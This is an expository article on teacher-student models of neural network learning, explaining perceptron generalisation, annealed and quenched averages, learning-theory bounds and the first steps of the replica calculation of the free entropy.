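# Teacher-student models of neural network learning and the replica calculation of their free entropy

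## The teacher, the student and the data

A teacher-student model is a learning problem in which the researcher knows the correct answer in advance. One neural network, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels a set of random inputs. A second network, the student, is trained on these examples to label new inputs as the teacher would. Physicists, statisticians and computer scientists use such models to work out how many examples a network needs before it generalises, meaning that it correctly labels inputs outside its training set. Because the researcher chose both the teacher's rule and the distribution of the inputs, they can calculate the student's error as well as measure it. The usual tool for this calculation is the replica method, a technique from the physics of spin glasses, magnets whose atoms interact through random and conflicting couplings.

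Engel and Van den Broeck, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, begin with a network small enough to simulate. It has 20 inputs, each +1 or −1. The first ten encode one binary number and the last ten another, and the network should output +1 when the first number is larger. The network does this perfectly if its weights are descending powers of two for the first ten inputs and the negatives of those for the last ten. Engel and Van den Broeck instead started from random weights. They showed the network random strings with the correct answers, corrected the weights after each mistake until the network got every training example right, and then counted its errors over all $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible strings. Without training, the network got half of them wrong. A few hundred examples reduced the error rate to a small value, although they made up well under a thousandth of the possible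 inputs.

The hand-written weights are the teacher in this example. In the theory, the teacher is instead drawn at random, so the results describe a whole class of rules.

### A perceptron that labels random inputs

The 20-input network is a perceptron, the simplest neural network that can learn a classification, and Engel and Van den Broeck call it the "hydrogen atom" of the field. It has $d$ inputs, one weight per input and one output:

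$$\hat y=\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i\right).$$

The hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to the weight vector $w$ divides the $d$-dimensional input space in two. The perceptron outputs +1 for every input on the side $w$ points to and −1 for every input on the other side.

Two versions of the perceptron recur throughout the literature. In the spherical perceptron, the weights are real numbers whose squares add up to $d$, so $w$ lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. In the binary perceptron, each weight is +1 or −1, so $w$ is one of the $2^d$ corners of a hypercube inscribed in that sphere. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why the difference matters. Each training example rules out half of the sphere, so the weights that fit all $n$ examples form an intersection of half-spheres. This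 region is always one convex piece, and simple algorithms find a point in it quickly. The binary perceptron's solutions are the hypercube corners inside this region. They are separate points, and a path from one to another may have to pass through corners that violate the training data.

Lucibello and Malatesta generate the data in three steps, and most authors do the same with small variations:

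1. Draw the teacher's weights $w^*$ at random from a probability distribution called the prior. For the binary perceptron each $w^*_i$ is ±1 with equal probability. For the continuous case each is a standard Gaussian number, which at large $d$ comes to the same thing as a uniform draw from the sphere.
2. Draw $n$ input vectors $x^1,\dots,x^n$, every component an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance one.
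3. Label each input with the teacher: $y^\mu=\operatorname{sign}(w^*\cdot x^\mu/\sqrt d)$.

The student receives the $n$ pairs $(x^\mu,y^\mu)$ but not $w^*$. The factor $1/\sqrt d$ keeps the weighted sum of order one for any $d$. Inputs with ±1 components could replace the Gaussian ones, because at large $d$ only the mean and variance of the components enter the calculation.

### Output channels and the limit of many weights

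The sign is only one way to turn a weighted sum into a label. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) treats all such rules together. It writes the teacher's weighted sum as $z^\mu=w^*\cdot x^\mu/\sqrt d$ and draws the label from a probability distribution $P_{\rm out}(y\mid z)$, called the output channel. For the noiseless perceptron, the channel puts probability one on $\operatorname{sign}(z)$. If $y$ is $z$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$, the model is linear regression. The channel $y=|z|$ describes measurements that lose the sign, much like the problem in optics and X-ray crystallography where a detector records only the amplitude of a wave. With $y=\max(0,z)$, the model is a single unit of a type common in modern networks.

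The analysis takes $d$ and $n$ to infinity while keeping their ratio $\alpha=n/d$, the number of examples per weight, fixed. In classical statistics, the number of unknowns stays fixed as the amount of data grows, so nearly any sensible method finds the answer. At fixed $\alpha$, the data remain scarce relative to the unknowns. A binary teacher contains $d$ bits and each ±1 label carries at most one bit, so a student needs at least one example per weight to identify the teacher.

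In the 20-weight simulation, the error varied from one training set to the next, so Engel and Van den Broeck averaged it over 1,000 sets. Barbier and colleagues show that for large $d$ the alignment between the teacher and a typical student is the same for almost every dataset, so a single curve of alignment against $\alpha$ describes almost all of them.

### The posterior and three students

Bayes' rule states exactly what the training data reveal about the teacher. Multiply the prior probability of a weight vector by the probability that it would have produced the observed labels, and normalise:

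$$P(w\mid \text{data})=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{d}P_0(w_i)\prod_{\mu=1}^{n}P_{\rm out}\!\left(y^\mu\,\Big|\,\frac{w\cdot x^\mu}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

This distribution is the posterior. $P_0$ is the prior for a single weight, and the normaliser $Z$ is the quantity that the replica method is used to compute. When the labels contain no noise, the second product equals one for weights that reproduce every training label and zero for all others. The posterior then spreads evenly over the weights that fit, which form the version space, and $Z$ is the prior probability of that set.

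An example with three binary weights, and so eight possible teachers, shows how students can use the posterior differently. Suppose the only training input is $(1.0,\,-0.5,\,0.2)$ and the teacher labels it +1. The first component is larger in magnitude than the other two combined, so exactly the four vectors with $w_1=+1$ fit. The posterior gives each a probability of one quarter, and $Z=1/2$. Three of these four vectors label a new input, $(0.6,\,0.5,\,0.4)$, as +1, and the fourth, $(+1,-1,-1)$, labels it −1.

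The matched student, also called Bayes-optimal, uses the correct prior and channel and predicts with the whole posterior. Here it takes a vote, answers +1, and is wrong with probability 1/4. The Gibbs student is a single weight vector drawn at random from the posterior. Its answer and the teacher's label are independent, and each is +1 with probability 3/4, so it is wrong with probability $2\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14=3/8$. The loss-minimising student, which is closest to ordinary practice, uses the weights that minimise some training loss. With the logistic loss, which is smaller when the weighted sum is large and has the right sign, it picks $(+1,-1,+1)$. That vector is no more probable given the data than the other three, so the preference for it comes from the loss function.

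No student can beat the matched one on average. Given the training data and a new input, let $p$ be the posterior probability that the teacher's label is +1. Because the teacher was drawn from the prior, $p$ is the true frequency of +1 among all the teachers that could have produced these data. A student that answers +1 errs with probability $1-p$, and one that answers −1 errs with probability $p$. The vote chooses the answer with the smaller error probability. The Gibbs student errs with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most twice the vote's error. The result holds only on average, because a student fixed to one weight vector would be perfect if the teacher happened to be that vector, though useless otherwise.

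The matched student's best prediction depends on how error is measured. For ±1 labels it is the majority vote, and for squared error it is the posterior average of the output. Barbier and colleagues point out that many practical algorithms instead average the weights first, then pass the averaged vector through the output function. For the sign perceptron this gives the same answer as the majority vote, but for a general channel judged by squared error it does worse than the posterior average of the output.

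### From overlap to error rate

One number measures how close a student is to its teacher. The overlap is

$$m=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,w^*_i .$$

Both vectors have length $\sqrt d$, so $m$ is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. It equals 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A student chosen without using the data has an overlap near zero when $d$ is large. If the weights are binary and $k$ of the student's $d$ signs differ from the teacher's, then $m=1-2k/d$.

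The overlap fixes the error rate of a sign perceptron, and Lucibello and Malatesta derive the formula with a picture in place of an integral. Take the flat plane that contains both arrows, $w$ and $w^*$. The two networks' answers to an input $x$ depend only on the shadow that $x$ casts on this plane. Within it, the teacher's boundary between +1 and −1 is the line perpendicular to $w^*$ and the student's is the line perpendicular to $w$. Two lines at right angles to two arrows cross at the same angle as the arrows, $\theta$. The networks disagree on inputs whose shadows fall between the lines, in two opposite wedges of angle $\theta$ each. A Gaussian input has no preferred direction, so its shadow points every way with equal probability and lands in one of the wedges with probability $2\theta/2\pi$. The student's generalisation error $\varepsilon$, the probability that it mislabels a new input,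 is therefore

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\theta}{\pi}=\frac{\arccos m}{\pi}.$$

An overlap of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, so the student gets one in three new inputs wrong. An overlap of 0.9 means an angle of about 25.8 degrees and an error of 14.4%. In a binary perceptron with 1,000 weights, students with these overlaps have 250 and 50 weights of the wrong sign, respectively.

In the second case, a student with 95% of its signs right still mislabels one input in seven, because the cosine is flat near zero angle. For $m$ close to 1, the error is roughly $\sqrt{2(1-m)}/\pi$. One wrong sign among $d$ gives $m=1-2/d$ and an error of about $2/(\pi\sqrt d)$, or 2% when $d$ is 1,000. For a noisy channel, the same formula gives the rate of disagreement with the teacher's noiseless sign. If the student's vector has a different length, the cosine of the angle replaces $m$.

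### What the setting isolates

Suppose a network trained on medical images mislabels 12% of new ones. More images or a better training algorithm might help, or the labels might be too unreliable for either to help. It is hard to tell which, because nobody knows the true rule. In a teacher-student model with a matched prior and channel, the student can represent the rule exactly (the rule is called realisable), so errors can come only from too few examples, noise in the labels, or the algorithm.

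The student's error can be split into parts due to noise, limited data and the algorithm. If the channel flips 5% of the labels at random, even the teacher's own weights disagree with 5% of new labels, which is the noise floor. The matched student's error at a given $\alpha$ lies above this floor because it has only $\alpha d$ examples. Any further error made by an actual algorithm is due to the algorithm. In *Statistical physics of inference*, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) organise the subject around two corresponding questions: whether the data contain enough information to recover the hidden variables, and whether an efficient algorithm can extract it. The matched student's error bears only on the first question. Computing its vote for a binary perceptron in principle means weighing all $2^d$ weight vectors, so practical algorithms may not reach its error.

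A researcher can then relax the match one piece at a time. In one variant that Zdeborová and Krzakala study, the student has the right form of prior and channel but lacks the value of a parameter, such as the noise variance $\Delta$. They start from a full match because it makes the connection to statistical physics most transparent, not because they consider Bayesian methods more correct than others. They leave out the usual case in practice, where someone has data but no idea what produced them.

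### Typical case and worst case

Learning theorists in computer science have mostly sought stronger guarantees, which hold whatever the inputs and the rule. The classic guarantee uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way. For the perceptron, it equals $d$. If the class contains the true rule, any student that fits $n$ training examples has, with high probability, a generalisation error of at most order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. Otherwise, the bound weakens to the best error the class can reach plus a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

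*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, compares this with the binary perceptron, where the smallest non-zero error comes from a single wrong sign and is of order $1/\sqrt d$. A bound of order $d/n$ drops below that value, and so guarantees perfect learning, only when $n$ reaches order $d^{3/2}$. A student with error $\varepsilon$ fits $n$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so students with larger errors are eliminated faster. The standard argument ignores this difference and treats every student worse than some $\varepsilon$ as if its error were exactly $\varepsilon$. Haussler and colleagues instead group the students by their number of wrong signs, calculate each group's error from the arccosine formula, and add up the expected number of students with at least one wrong sign that still fit the data. Above $\alpha=1.448$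 this sum vanishes as $d$ grows, and any student that fits the data has zero error with probability approaching one. The number of examples needed is therefore proportional to $d$. For 1,000 weights it is about 1,450, whereas the $d^{3/2}$ scaling suggests something like 30,000.

For any class of networks, there is some input distribution on which the error is about as large as the VC bound allows. Haussler and colleagues get their sharper result by assuming inputs with no preferred direction and a finite set of students, and anyone who changes the input distribution has to redo the calculation.

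Rademacher complexity, a more recent measure, takes the inputs into account and is worst-case only over the labels. To compute it, we replace the training labels with coin flips and find the student that fits them best. If this student gets a fraction $e$ of them wrong, the complexity is $1-2e$, which is one if the class can fit pure noise and zero if it can do no better than chance. For large $n$, the complexity bounds the gap between generalisation error and training error for every student in the class at once.

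Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* that physicists had been computing the Rademacher complexity for decades under another name. In the storage problem there is no teacher and the labels are random, so every student is wrong on half of all new inputs. The question is how many labels the weights can fit: two per weight for the spherical perceptron and about 0.83 for the binary one. Below two examples per weight, the spherical perceptron therefore has a Rademacher complexity of one and the bound permits any error, even though a student of a spherical teacher has already learned a good deal by then.

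The gap persists when data are plentiful. Abbara and colleagues studied the committee machine, a network whose $K$ hidden perceptrons decide the label by majority vote. For large $\alpha$, the Rademacher bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt\alpha$, while the error of a Gibbs student shrinks as $1/\alpha$. (They define the Gibbs error as one minus the average product of the two networks' outputs, which is twice the misclassification rate; halving it widens the gap.) They attribute the gap to the fact that the bound allows for labels unrelated to the inputs, whereas a teacher's labels depend on the inputs. This does not imply that the teacher-student error predicts how a network will perform on photographs, whose labels and pixels do not come from such a teacher.

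### Where the setting came from

The storage problem came before the teacher-student problem. Physicists in the 1980s mostly studied networks as memories, with fixed weights and neurons that changed state. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner published two papers, one of them with Bernard Derrida, that fixed the patterns and treated the weights as the variables. She calculated the volume of weight space that reproduces a given set of random labels, and found the capacity as the point where this volume vanishes. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, stressed that the method yields far more than the capacity, including the number of networks that make a given number of errors and the distribution of overlaps between networks that store the same patterns.

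Zdeborová and Krzakala trace the teacher-student setting to a perceptron problem in Gardner and Derrida (1989), *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*. In this problem, which Gardner and Derrida called model B, a second perceptron supplies the labels. The paper appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Physics A* in memory of Gardner, who died in June 1988, aged 30.

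In 1990, Géza Györgyi worked out the learning curve of the binary perceptron, as did Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*. They found that the error jumps to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight (published values are 1.245 and 1.249). Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, then set out a general framework in which stochastic training leaves the student in a Gibbs distribution, which favours low training error more strongly at lower temperatures. The framework covers rules that the student's architecture cannot reproduce as well as rules that it can.

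Proofs came more slowly. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that with 2.0821 examples per weight the teacher is almost surely the only binary perceptron that fits. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, lowered the figure to 1.448. They also showed that counting the expected number of other perceptrons that fit cannot give a lower figure, because below 1.448 that number grows exponentially. The gap between 1.448 and 1.25 remained until 2017, when Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for a broad class of priors and channels.

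## The free entropy and why its average is hard to compute

The formula that Barbier and colleagues proved gives the value of one quantity, the free entropy, and the matched student's overlap and error follow from it. The starting point is the normaliser of the posterior,

$$Z=\sum_{w}P_0(w)\prod_{\mu=1}^{n}P_{\rm out}\!\left(y^\mu\,\Big|\,\frac{w\cdot x^\mu}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $P_0(w)$ is the prior probability of the whole weight vector, and an integral replaces the sum if the weights are continuous. Physicists call $Z$ the partition function. Without label noise, $Z$ is the prior probability of the version space. With noise, every weight vector contributes something. If the channel flips 5% of the labels at random, a vector collects a factor of 0.95 for each label it matches and 0.05 for each label it misses, so one extra training error makes its contribution 19 times smaller.

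For ±1 labels, each new example multiplies $Z$ by a number no larger than one, and $Z$ shrinks exponentially as the data accumulate. The free entropy is the rate of this shrinkage per weight:

$$\phi=\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\,\mathbb E\ln Z .$$

The average $\mathbb E$ runs over teachers, inputs and label noise, with $\alpha=n/d$ fixed. The free entropy here is normalised by the number of weights, whereas *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), a paper on two-layer networks, normalises it by the number of examples.

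### Volume, label entropy and information

In the noiseless case, $Z$ is the fraction of the volume of weight space that fits the data, which is about $e^{d\phi}$ for a typical dataset. With binary weights there are $2^d$ possible vectors, so about $e^{d(\phi+\ln 2)}$ of them fit the data. The exponent $\phi+\ln 2$ is 0.693 without data and falls to zero when hardly any vector besides the teacher remains. Many papers include the $\ln 2$ in $\phi$ for binary weights.

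$Z$ is also the probability of seeing the training labels on the given inputs without knowing the teacher, which Bayesian statisticians call the evidence. Suppose the training set for the three-weight perceptron now contains both of its inputs. Three of the eight possible teachers label both inputs +1, and one labels them (+1, −1), so $Z$ is 3/8 for the first pair of labels and 1/8 for the second. Reversing every weight reverses both labels, so $Z$ is also 3/8 for (−1, −1) and 1/8 for (−1, +1). The four values add up to one because they are the probabilities of all the possible pairs of labels.

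Averaging the logarithm of a probability gives minus an entropy, so

$$\mathbb E\ln Z=-H(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs}).$$

In the example both sides equal −1.26 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms; one bit is 0.693 nats). With continuous labels, $Z$ is a probability density, which can exceed one, so $\phi$ can be positive when the noise is small.

The third reading relates the free entropy to the information the labels carry about the teacher. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation for noiseless labels. Someone who knows the teacher and the inputs can predict every label, so all of the labels' entropy is information about the teacher, and $-\phi$ is the mutual information per weight between the teacher and the labels. With noise, part of the label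 entropy comes from the noise, and we have to subtract it. Flipping 5% of the labels adds 0.199 nats per label, so the information per weight is $-\phi-0.199\,\alpha$. For Gaussian noise, the constant per label is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\Delta)$. These constants depend only on the channel, so they do not affect where the transitions lie.

The information reading gives bounds without any hard calculation. A ±1 label carries at most $\ln 2$ nats, which for noiseless labels gives

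$$-\alpha\ln 2\le\phi\le 0 .$$

The weights of a binary teacher contain only $\ln 2$ nats each, so $\phi$ also cannot fall below $-\ln 2$. It reaches that floor at about 1.245 examples per weight, so the labels up to that point have supplied 0.8 bits each on average. Later labels supply less than earlier ones because the student can partly predict them. In the three-weight example, the first label supplies 0.693 nats and the second supplies 0.562 on average. Benatti and colleagues point out that the slope $-\partial\phi/\partial\alpha$ equals the student's remaining uncertainty about the next label.

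A student can have a lot of information about the teacher and still predict badly. Benatti and colleagues studied a perceptron modelled on a simple quantum circuit, in which the label alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum increases. When the alternation is fast, a student with a small overlap with the teacher can predict each new label barely better than chance. Each label then carries almost a full bit about the teacher, but the student still gets about half of all new inputs wrong. At one of the frequencies they computed, their replica calculation gives an error of 0.49999 just below 3.21 examples per weight and 0.19 just above. Below that threshold, the labels greatly narrow the set of possible teachers, but the remaining teachers still point in almost every direction.

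### Why the logarithm settles down and $Z$ does not

The definition of $\phi$ averages $\ln Z$. Averaging $Z$ first would be far easier but would give a misleading answer, for a reason that has little to do with neural networks. *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, by Bordelon, Shan and colleagues, illustrates this with coin flips. A number starts at 1 and doubles each time a coin lands heads. Each flip multiplies the number by 3/2 on average, so its mean after $n$ flips is $(3/2)^n$. But a typical run has about $n/2$ heads and ends near $2^{n/2}$, or about $1.41^n$.

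With 100 coins, the mean is about 360 times the typical result. About half of the mean comes from runs with 67 or more heads, which happen roughly once in 2,300 attempts. With 1,000 coins the ratio exceeds $10^{25}$, and the runs responsible are so rare that no simulation would produce one. The logarithm of the result is $\ln 2$ times the number of heads, so for 1,000 coins it nearly always lies within 10% of its mean.

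$Z$ is a product of the same kind, in which each factor is the probability of one training label given the earlier data. Unlike the coins, these factors depend on one another, but replacing one training example usually changes $\ln Z$ by an amount that does not grow with $d$. With $n$ proportional to $d$, such changes add up to fluctuations of order $\sqrt d$ around a total of order $d$. Dividing by $d$ leaves fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt d$, so $\frac1d\ln Z$ is nearly the same for almost every large dataset. Physicists call such a quantity self-averaging, and Barbier and colleagues prove this convergence for their class of models. $Z$ itself varies widely between datasets, because a fluctuation of order $\sqrt d$ in $\ln Z$ multiplies $Z$ by a huge or tiny factor.

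In the terminology of spin-glass physics, $\mathbb E\ln Z$ is the quenched average, in which each dataset stays fixed while we sum over the weights, and $\ln\mathbb E Z$ is the annealed average. The annealed average counts each dataset in proportion to its $Z$, so a rare dataset that excludes few students can outweigh all the ordinary ones.

### The annealed average for the binary perceptron

The annealed average is easy to compute because we can average over datasets before summing over weight vectors. For each weight vector, we then need only the probability that it fits a random dataset. By the arccosine formula, a student with overlap $m$ fits all $n$ examples with probability $(1-\arccos(m)/\pi)^n$.

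It remains to count the students at each overlap. A binary vector with overlap $m$ has a fraction $(1+m)/2$ of its signs right, and the number of such vectors grows as $e^{dH_2(m)}$ with

$$H_2(m)=-\frac{1+m}{2}\ln\frac{1+m}{2}-\frac{1-m}{2}\ln\frac{1-m}{2}.$$

Multiplying the count by the survival probability gives the expected number of fitting vectors at each overlap, and for large $d$ the overlap with the largest exponent outweighs the rest. With the $\ln 2$ built in,

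$$\phi_{\rm ann}=\max_m\left[H_2(m)+\alpha\ln\!\left(1-\frac{\arccos m}{\pi}\right)\right].$$

The first term is larger at small overlaps, where nearly all the vectors are, and the second is larger at large overlaps, because students close to the teacher agree with it on more examples. At $\alpha=1$ the bracket peaks at $m\approx0.50$ with a value of 0.157, so the expected number of fitting vectors is about $e^{0.157d}$. The bracket is negative for overlaps between about 0.965 and 1, where there are too few vectors for any to fit all the examples, so every fitting student other than the teacher has at least about 1.8% of its signs wrong. Haussler and colleagues describe the fitting students as an annulus, a ring separated from the teacher by an empty gap.

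At $m=1$ the bracket is zero for every $\alpha$, since the teacher always fits its own labels. As $\alpha$ grows, the peak gets lower and reaches zero at $\alpha\approx1.448$, where it lies near $m=0.70$. For larger $\alpha$ the maximum is at $m=1$. The annealed theory therefore predicts that the error jumps from about 25% to zero at 1.448 examples per weight. The sum over wrong signs in the previous section vanished at the same value, which Haussler and colleagues credit to Gardner and Derrida.

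The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb E\ln Z\le\ln\mathbb E Z$ and hence $\phi\le\phi_{\rm ann}$, as Lucibello and Malatesta note. The true free entropy therefore reaches zero no later than the annealed one, so 1.448 is only an upper bound on the transition. The replica calculation gives 1.245, and Haussler and colleagues report that this value agrees with computer enumerations of all weight vectors for up to 32 weights.

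For $\alpha$ between 1.245 and 1.448, the two averages disagree. At $\alpha=1.3$ with 1,000 weights, the annealed formula gives about $10^{20}$ expected solutions, while for nearly every dataset the teacher is the only one. The $10^{20}$ comes entirely from extremely rare datasets. Haussler and colleagues identify the cause when they discuss how tight their sum is: students that differ little tend to fit the same examples, so an example that one student fits is almost always fitted by its near neighbours too. Solutions other than the teacher therefore occur in large groups, and most datasets have none.

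### When the annealed average is good enough

The error of the annealed average shrinks when each example influences the student only weakly. The Gibbs distribution of Seung and colleagues weights each vector by $e^{-\beta E}$, where $E$ is its number of training errors and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At high temperature, $\beta$ is small, so a single error barely changes a vector's weight. The student then needs on the order of $d/\beta$ examples to learn anything. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, summarizes this as "Almost nothing is learned from infinitely many examples".

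In this limit the annealed average becomes exact. Let $\tilde\alpha=\beta n/d$ be the rescaled number of examples and $\varepsilon$ the generalisation error of a fixed student. Over random datasets, $\beta E$ has mean $\tilde\alpha d\,\varepsilon$ and variance $\beta\tilde\alpha d\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The average of $e^{-\beta E}$ differs from the exponential of the average of $-\beta E$ because of this variance, which has an extra factor of $\beta$, so its effect per weight vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero. The training error can then be replaced with the generalisation error, and the binary perceptron's free entropy becomes the maximum of $H_2(m)-\tilde\alpha\arccos(m)/\pi$.

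Biehl finds that, in this case, perfect learning becomes the best state at $\tilde\alpha\approx1.69$, while a poorly generalising state remains a local optimum until $\tilde\alpha\approx2.08$. These values include the factor $\beta$, so they are not comparable with 1.448. At $\beta=0.1$, the first corresponds to about 17 examples per weight. The error still jumps suddenly to zero, as it does in the noiseless problem at zero temperature.

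Simulations support using the annealed average as a first approximation at lower temperatures too. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* reports Monte Carlo runs on perceptrons with discrete weights, where the approximate theory was quantitatively accurate at high temperature and qualitatively right at low temperature. Seung and colleagues compared the annealed and high-temperature approximations with the replica theory for several perceptrons and found both very good when the student could represent the rule. Both are still used for harder architectures. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) takes the high-temperature limit to obtain learning curves for two-layer networks with more hidden units than inputs. Training error and generalisation error are equal in this limit, so such curves cannot show overfitting.

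When the student cannot represent the rule, both papers from the early 1990s found that the annealed approximation fails in general. The storage problem is the simplest example. Any weight vector fits $n$ random labels with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of binary solutions is $2^{d-n}$. This gives an annealed capacity of one label per weight, while the true value is about 0.83. For the spherical perceptron, the annealed approximation predicts no finite capacity, since $\frac1d\ln\mathbb E Z=-\alpha\ln 2$ stays finite for every $\alpha$. But almost no dataset with more than two labels per weight has a solution, and the average is positive only because of the few that do.

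For these problems, and for the true threshold of the matched binary perceptron, we need $\mathbb E\ln Z$. We could compute $\mathbb E Z$ easily by swapping the average over datasets with the sum over weights, but the logarithm now sits between them and prevents the swap. A computer can list all the binary weight vectors for 32 weights, but for 1,000 there are about $10^{301}$. The replica method avoids the logarithm by averaging positive integer powers of $Z$, for which the swap does work, and then continuing the result to power zero.

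## The replica calculation step by step

The calculation is easiest to follow for the noiseless perceptron with ±1 weights. Let $Z$ count the weight vectors that fit all $n$ training examples, so that $\phi$ equals $\ln 2$ when there are no data. Write $u^\mu=w^*\cdot x^\mu/\sqrt d$ for the teacher's weighted sum on example $\mu$ and $v^\mu=w\cdot x^\mu/\sqrt d$ for the student's. The student fits the example when the two sums have the same sign, so

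$$Z=\sum_{w\in\{-1,+1\}^d}\ \prod_{\mu=1}^{n}\Theta(u^\mu v^\mu),$$

where $\Theta(t)$ is 1 for positive $t$ and 0 otherwise. The teacher always fits its own labels, so $Z$ is at least one and its logarithm is finite.

We can take the teacher to be the vector of all ones. If a teacher's third weight is −1, we can flip the sign of the third weight in the teacher and in every student, and the sign of the third component in every input. All the weighted sums stay the same, and the flipped inputs have the same Gaussian distribution as before. The average over datasets is therefore the same for every teacher, and a student's overlap with the all-ones teacher is the average of the student's weights.

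### From a logarithm to whole-number powers

The method starts from the replica identity,

$$\mathbb E\ln Z=\lim_{s\to0}\frac{\mathbb E Z^s-1}{s}.$$

For small $s$, $Z^s=e^{s\ln Z}$ is approximately $1+s\ln Z$, so $(Z^s-1)/s$ tends to $\ln Z$ as $s\to0$. Since $\ln(1+\epsilon)\approx\epsilon$ for small $\epsilon$, $\frac1s\ln\mathbb E Z^s$ tends to $\mathbb E\ln Z$ in the same limit. This logarithmic form is more convenient when $Z$ grows exponentially with $d$.

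The coin-flip example, in which a number doubles with every head, illustrates the identity. Each flip multiplies the number's $s$-th power by $2^s$ or by 1, so after $n$ flips the average of the $s$-th power is $\left(\frac{1+2^s}{2}\right)^n$. The growth rate per flip, $\frac1s\ln\frac{1+2^s}{2}$, is 0.458 at $s=2$, 0.405 at $s=1$ (the annealed value), and 0.353 at $s=0.1$. As $s$ goes to zero, it approaches $\frac12\ln2\approx0.347$, which is the growth rate of a typical run, obtained without averaging a logarithm.

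For the coins, the formula holds for every real $s$. For the perceptron, we can only derive it when $s$ is a whole number, because then

$$Z^s=\sum_{w^1,\dots,w^s}\ \prod_{\mu=1}^{n}\prod_{a=1}^{s}\Theta(u^\mu v_a^\mu)$$

is a sum over $s$ students who all face the same dataset. These copies are the replicas. The method finds a formula for $s=1,2,3,\dots$ and then inserts values of $s$ close to zero.

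This continuation is an assumption, because a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values between them. For example, $\sin(\pi s)$ is zero at every whole $s$ but has slope $\pi$ at $s=0$, and the calculation needs this slope. The method is still used well beyond the perceptron. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), which analyses networks that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of their inputs, begins its free-entropy calculation with the same identity and then introduces replicas for whole $s$.

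### Averaging over the inputs

We can now swap the average over datasets with the sum over weights. The examples are independent, so for a fixed set of $s$ students we need only the probability $P$ that all of them agree with the teacher on one random input. Then

$$\mathbb E Z^s=\sum_{w^1,\dots,w^s}P^{\,n}.$$

The probability $P$ involves the $s+1$ weighted sums $u,v_1,\dots,v_s$. For fixed weights, each is a sum of Gaussian inputs, so together they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their averages and products fix everything about them. Because different input components are independent and have variance one,

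$$\mathbb E[v_av_b]=\frac1d\sum_{i,j}w_i^a w_j^b\,\mathbb E[x_ix_j]=\frac1d\sum_i w_i^aw_i^b=q_{ab},\qquad \mathbb E[uv_a]=m_a .$$

Here $m_a$ is the overlap of student $a$ with the teacher and $q_{ab}$ is the overlap of students $a$ and $b$. Each sum has variance one. The input has $d$ components, but $P$ depends only on the overlaps.

In the definition of $Z^s$, no student's weights appear in another student's factors. Averaging over the data couples them. With one student, $P$ is $1-\arccos(m)/\pi$, the factor in the annealed formula. With two it is

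$$P=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin m_1+\arcsin m_2+\arcsin q_{12}}{2\pi}.$$

Suppose both students have overlap 0.5 with the teacher, so each fits a random example with probability 2/3. If their overlap with each other, $q_{12}$, is also 0.5, they both fit it with probability 1/2, compared with 4/9 if the two events were independent. If $q_{12}$ is −0.5, they never get the same input wrong, and the probability falls to 1/3. The annealed average failed because similar students tend to fit the same examples, and $q_{12}$ accounts for this.

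In replica calculations generally, the copies start out independent and the average over the data correlates them, as Loureiro (2024) points out in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*. But the average over $d$ input components becomes an average over $s+1$ numbers.

### Counting students by their overlaps

The sum over $w^1,\dots,w^s$ has $2^{ds}$ terms, but each term depends only on $s$ overlaps with the teacher and $s(s-1)/2$ overlaps between students. We can therefore group the terms by the values of these overlaps and count how many fall in each group.

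A delta function does the grouping. $\delta(t)$ is an infinitely narrow spike at $t=0$ with area one, so inserting $\delta(\sum_i w_i^a-d\,m_a)$ keeps only the weight vectors with overlap $m_a$. Its integral form is

$$\delta(t)=\int\frac{dk}{2\pi}\,e^{ikt}.$$

We rename $ik$ as $\hat m_a$ for the constraint on $m_a$ and as $\hat q_{ab}$ for the constraint on $q_{ab}$. These are the conjugate variables. They enter the exponent multiplied by $\sum_i w_i^a$ or $\sum_i w_i^aw_i^b$, which are plain sums over the weight index $i$. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the sum over all weight vectors splits into $d$ identical factors, one for each $i$. The number of combinations with given overlaps is then, up to factors that do not grow exponentially, an integral over the conjugates of $e^{dG_S}$, with

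$$G_S=-\sum_a m_a\hat m_a-\sum_{a<b}q_{ab}\hat q_{ab}+\ln\!\!\sum_{w_1,\dots,w_s=\pm1}\!\!\exp\!\Big(\sum_a\hat m_aw_a+\sum_{a<b}\hat q_{ab}w_aw_b\Big).$$

In the last sum, $w_a$ is the value of a single weight in copy $a$, so the sum has $2^s$ terms instead of $2^{ds}$.

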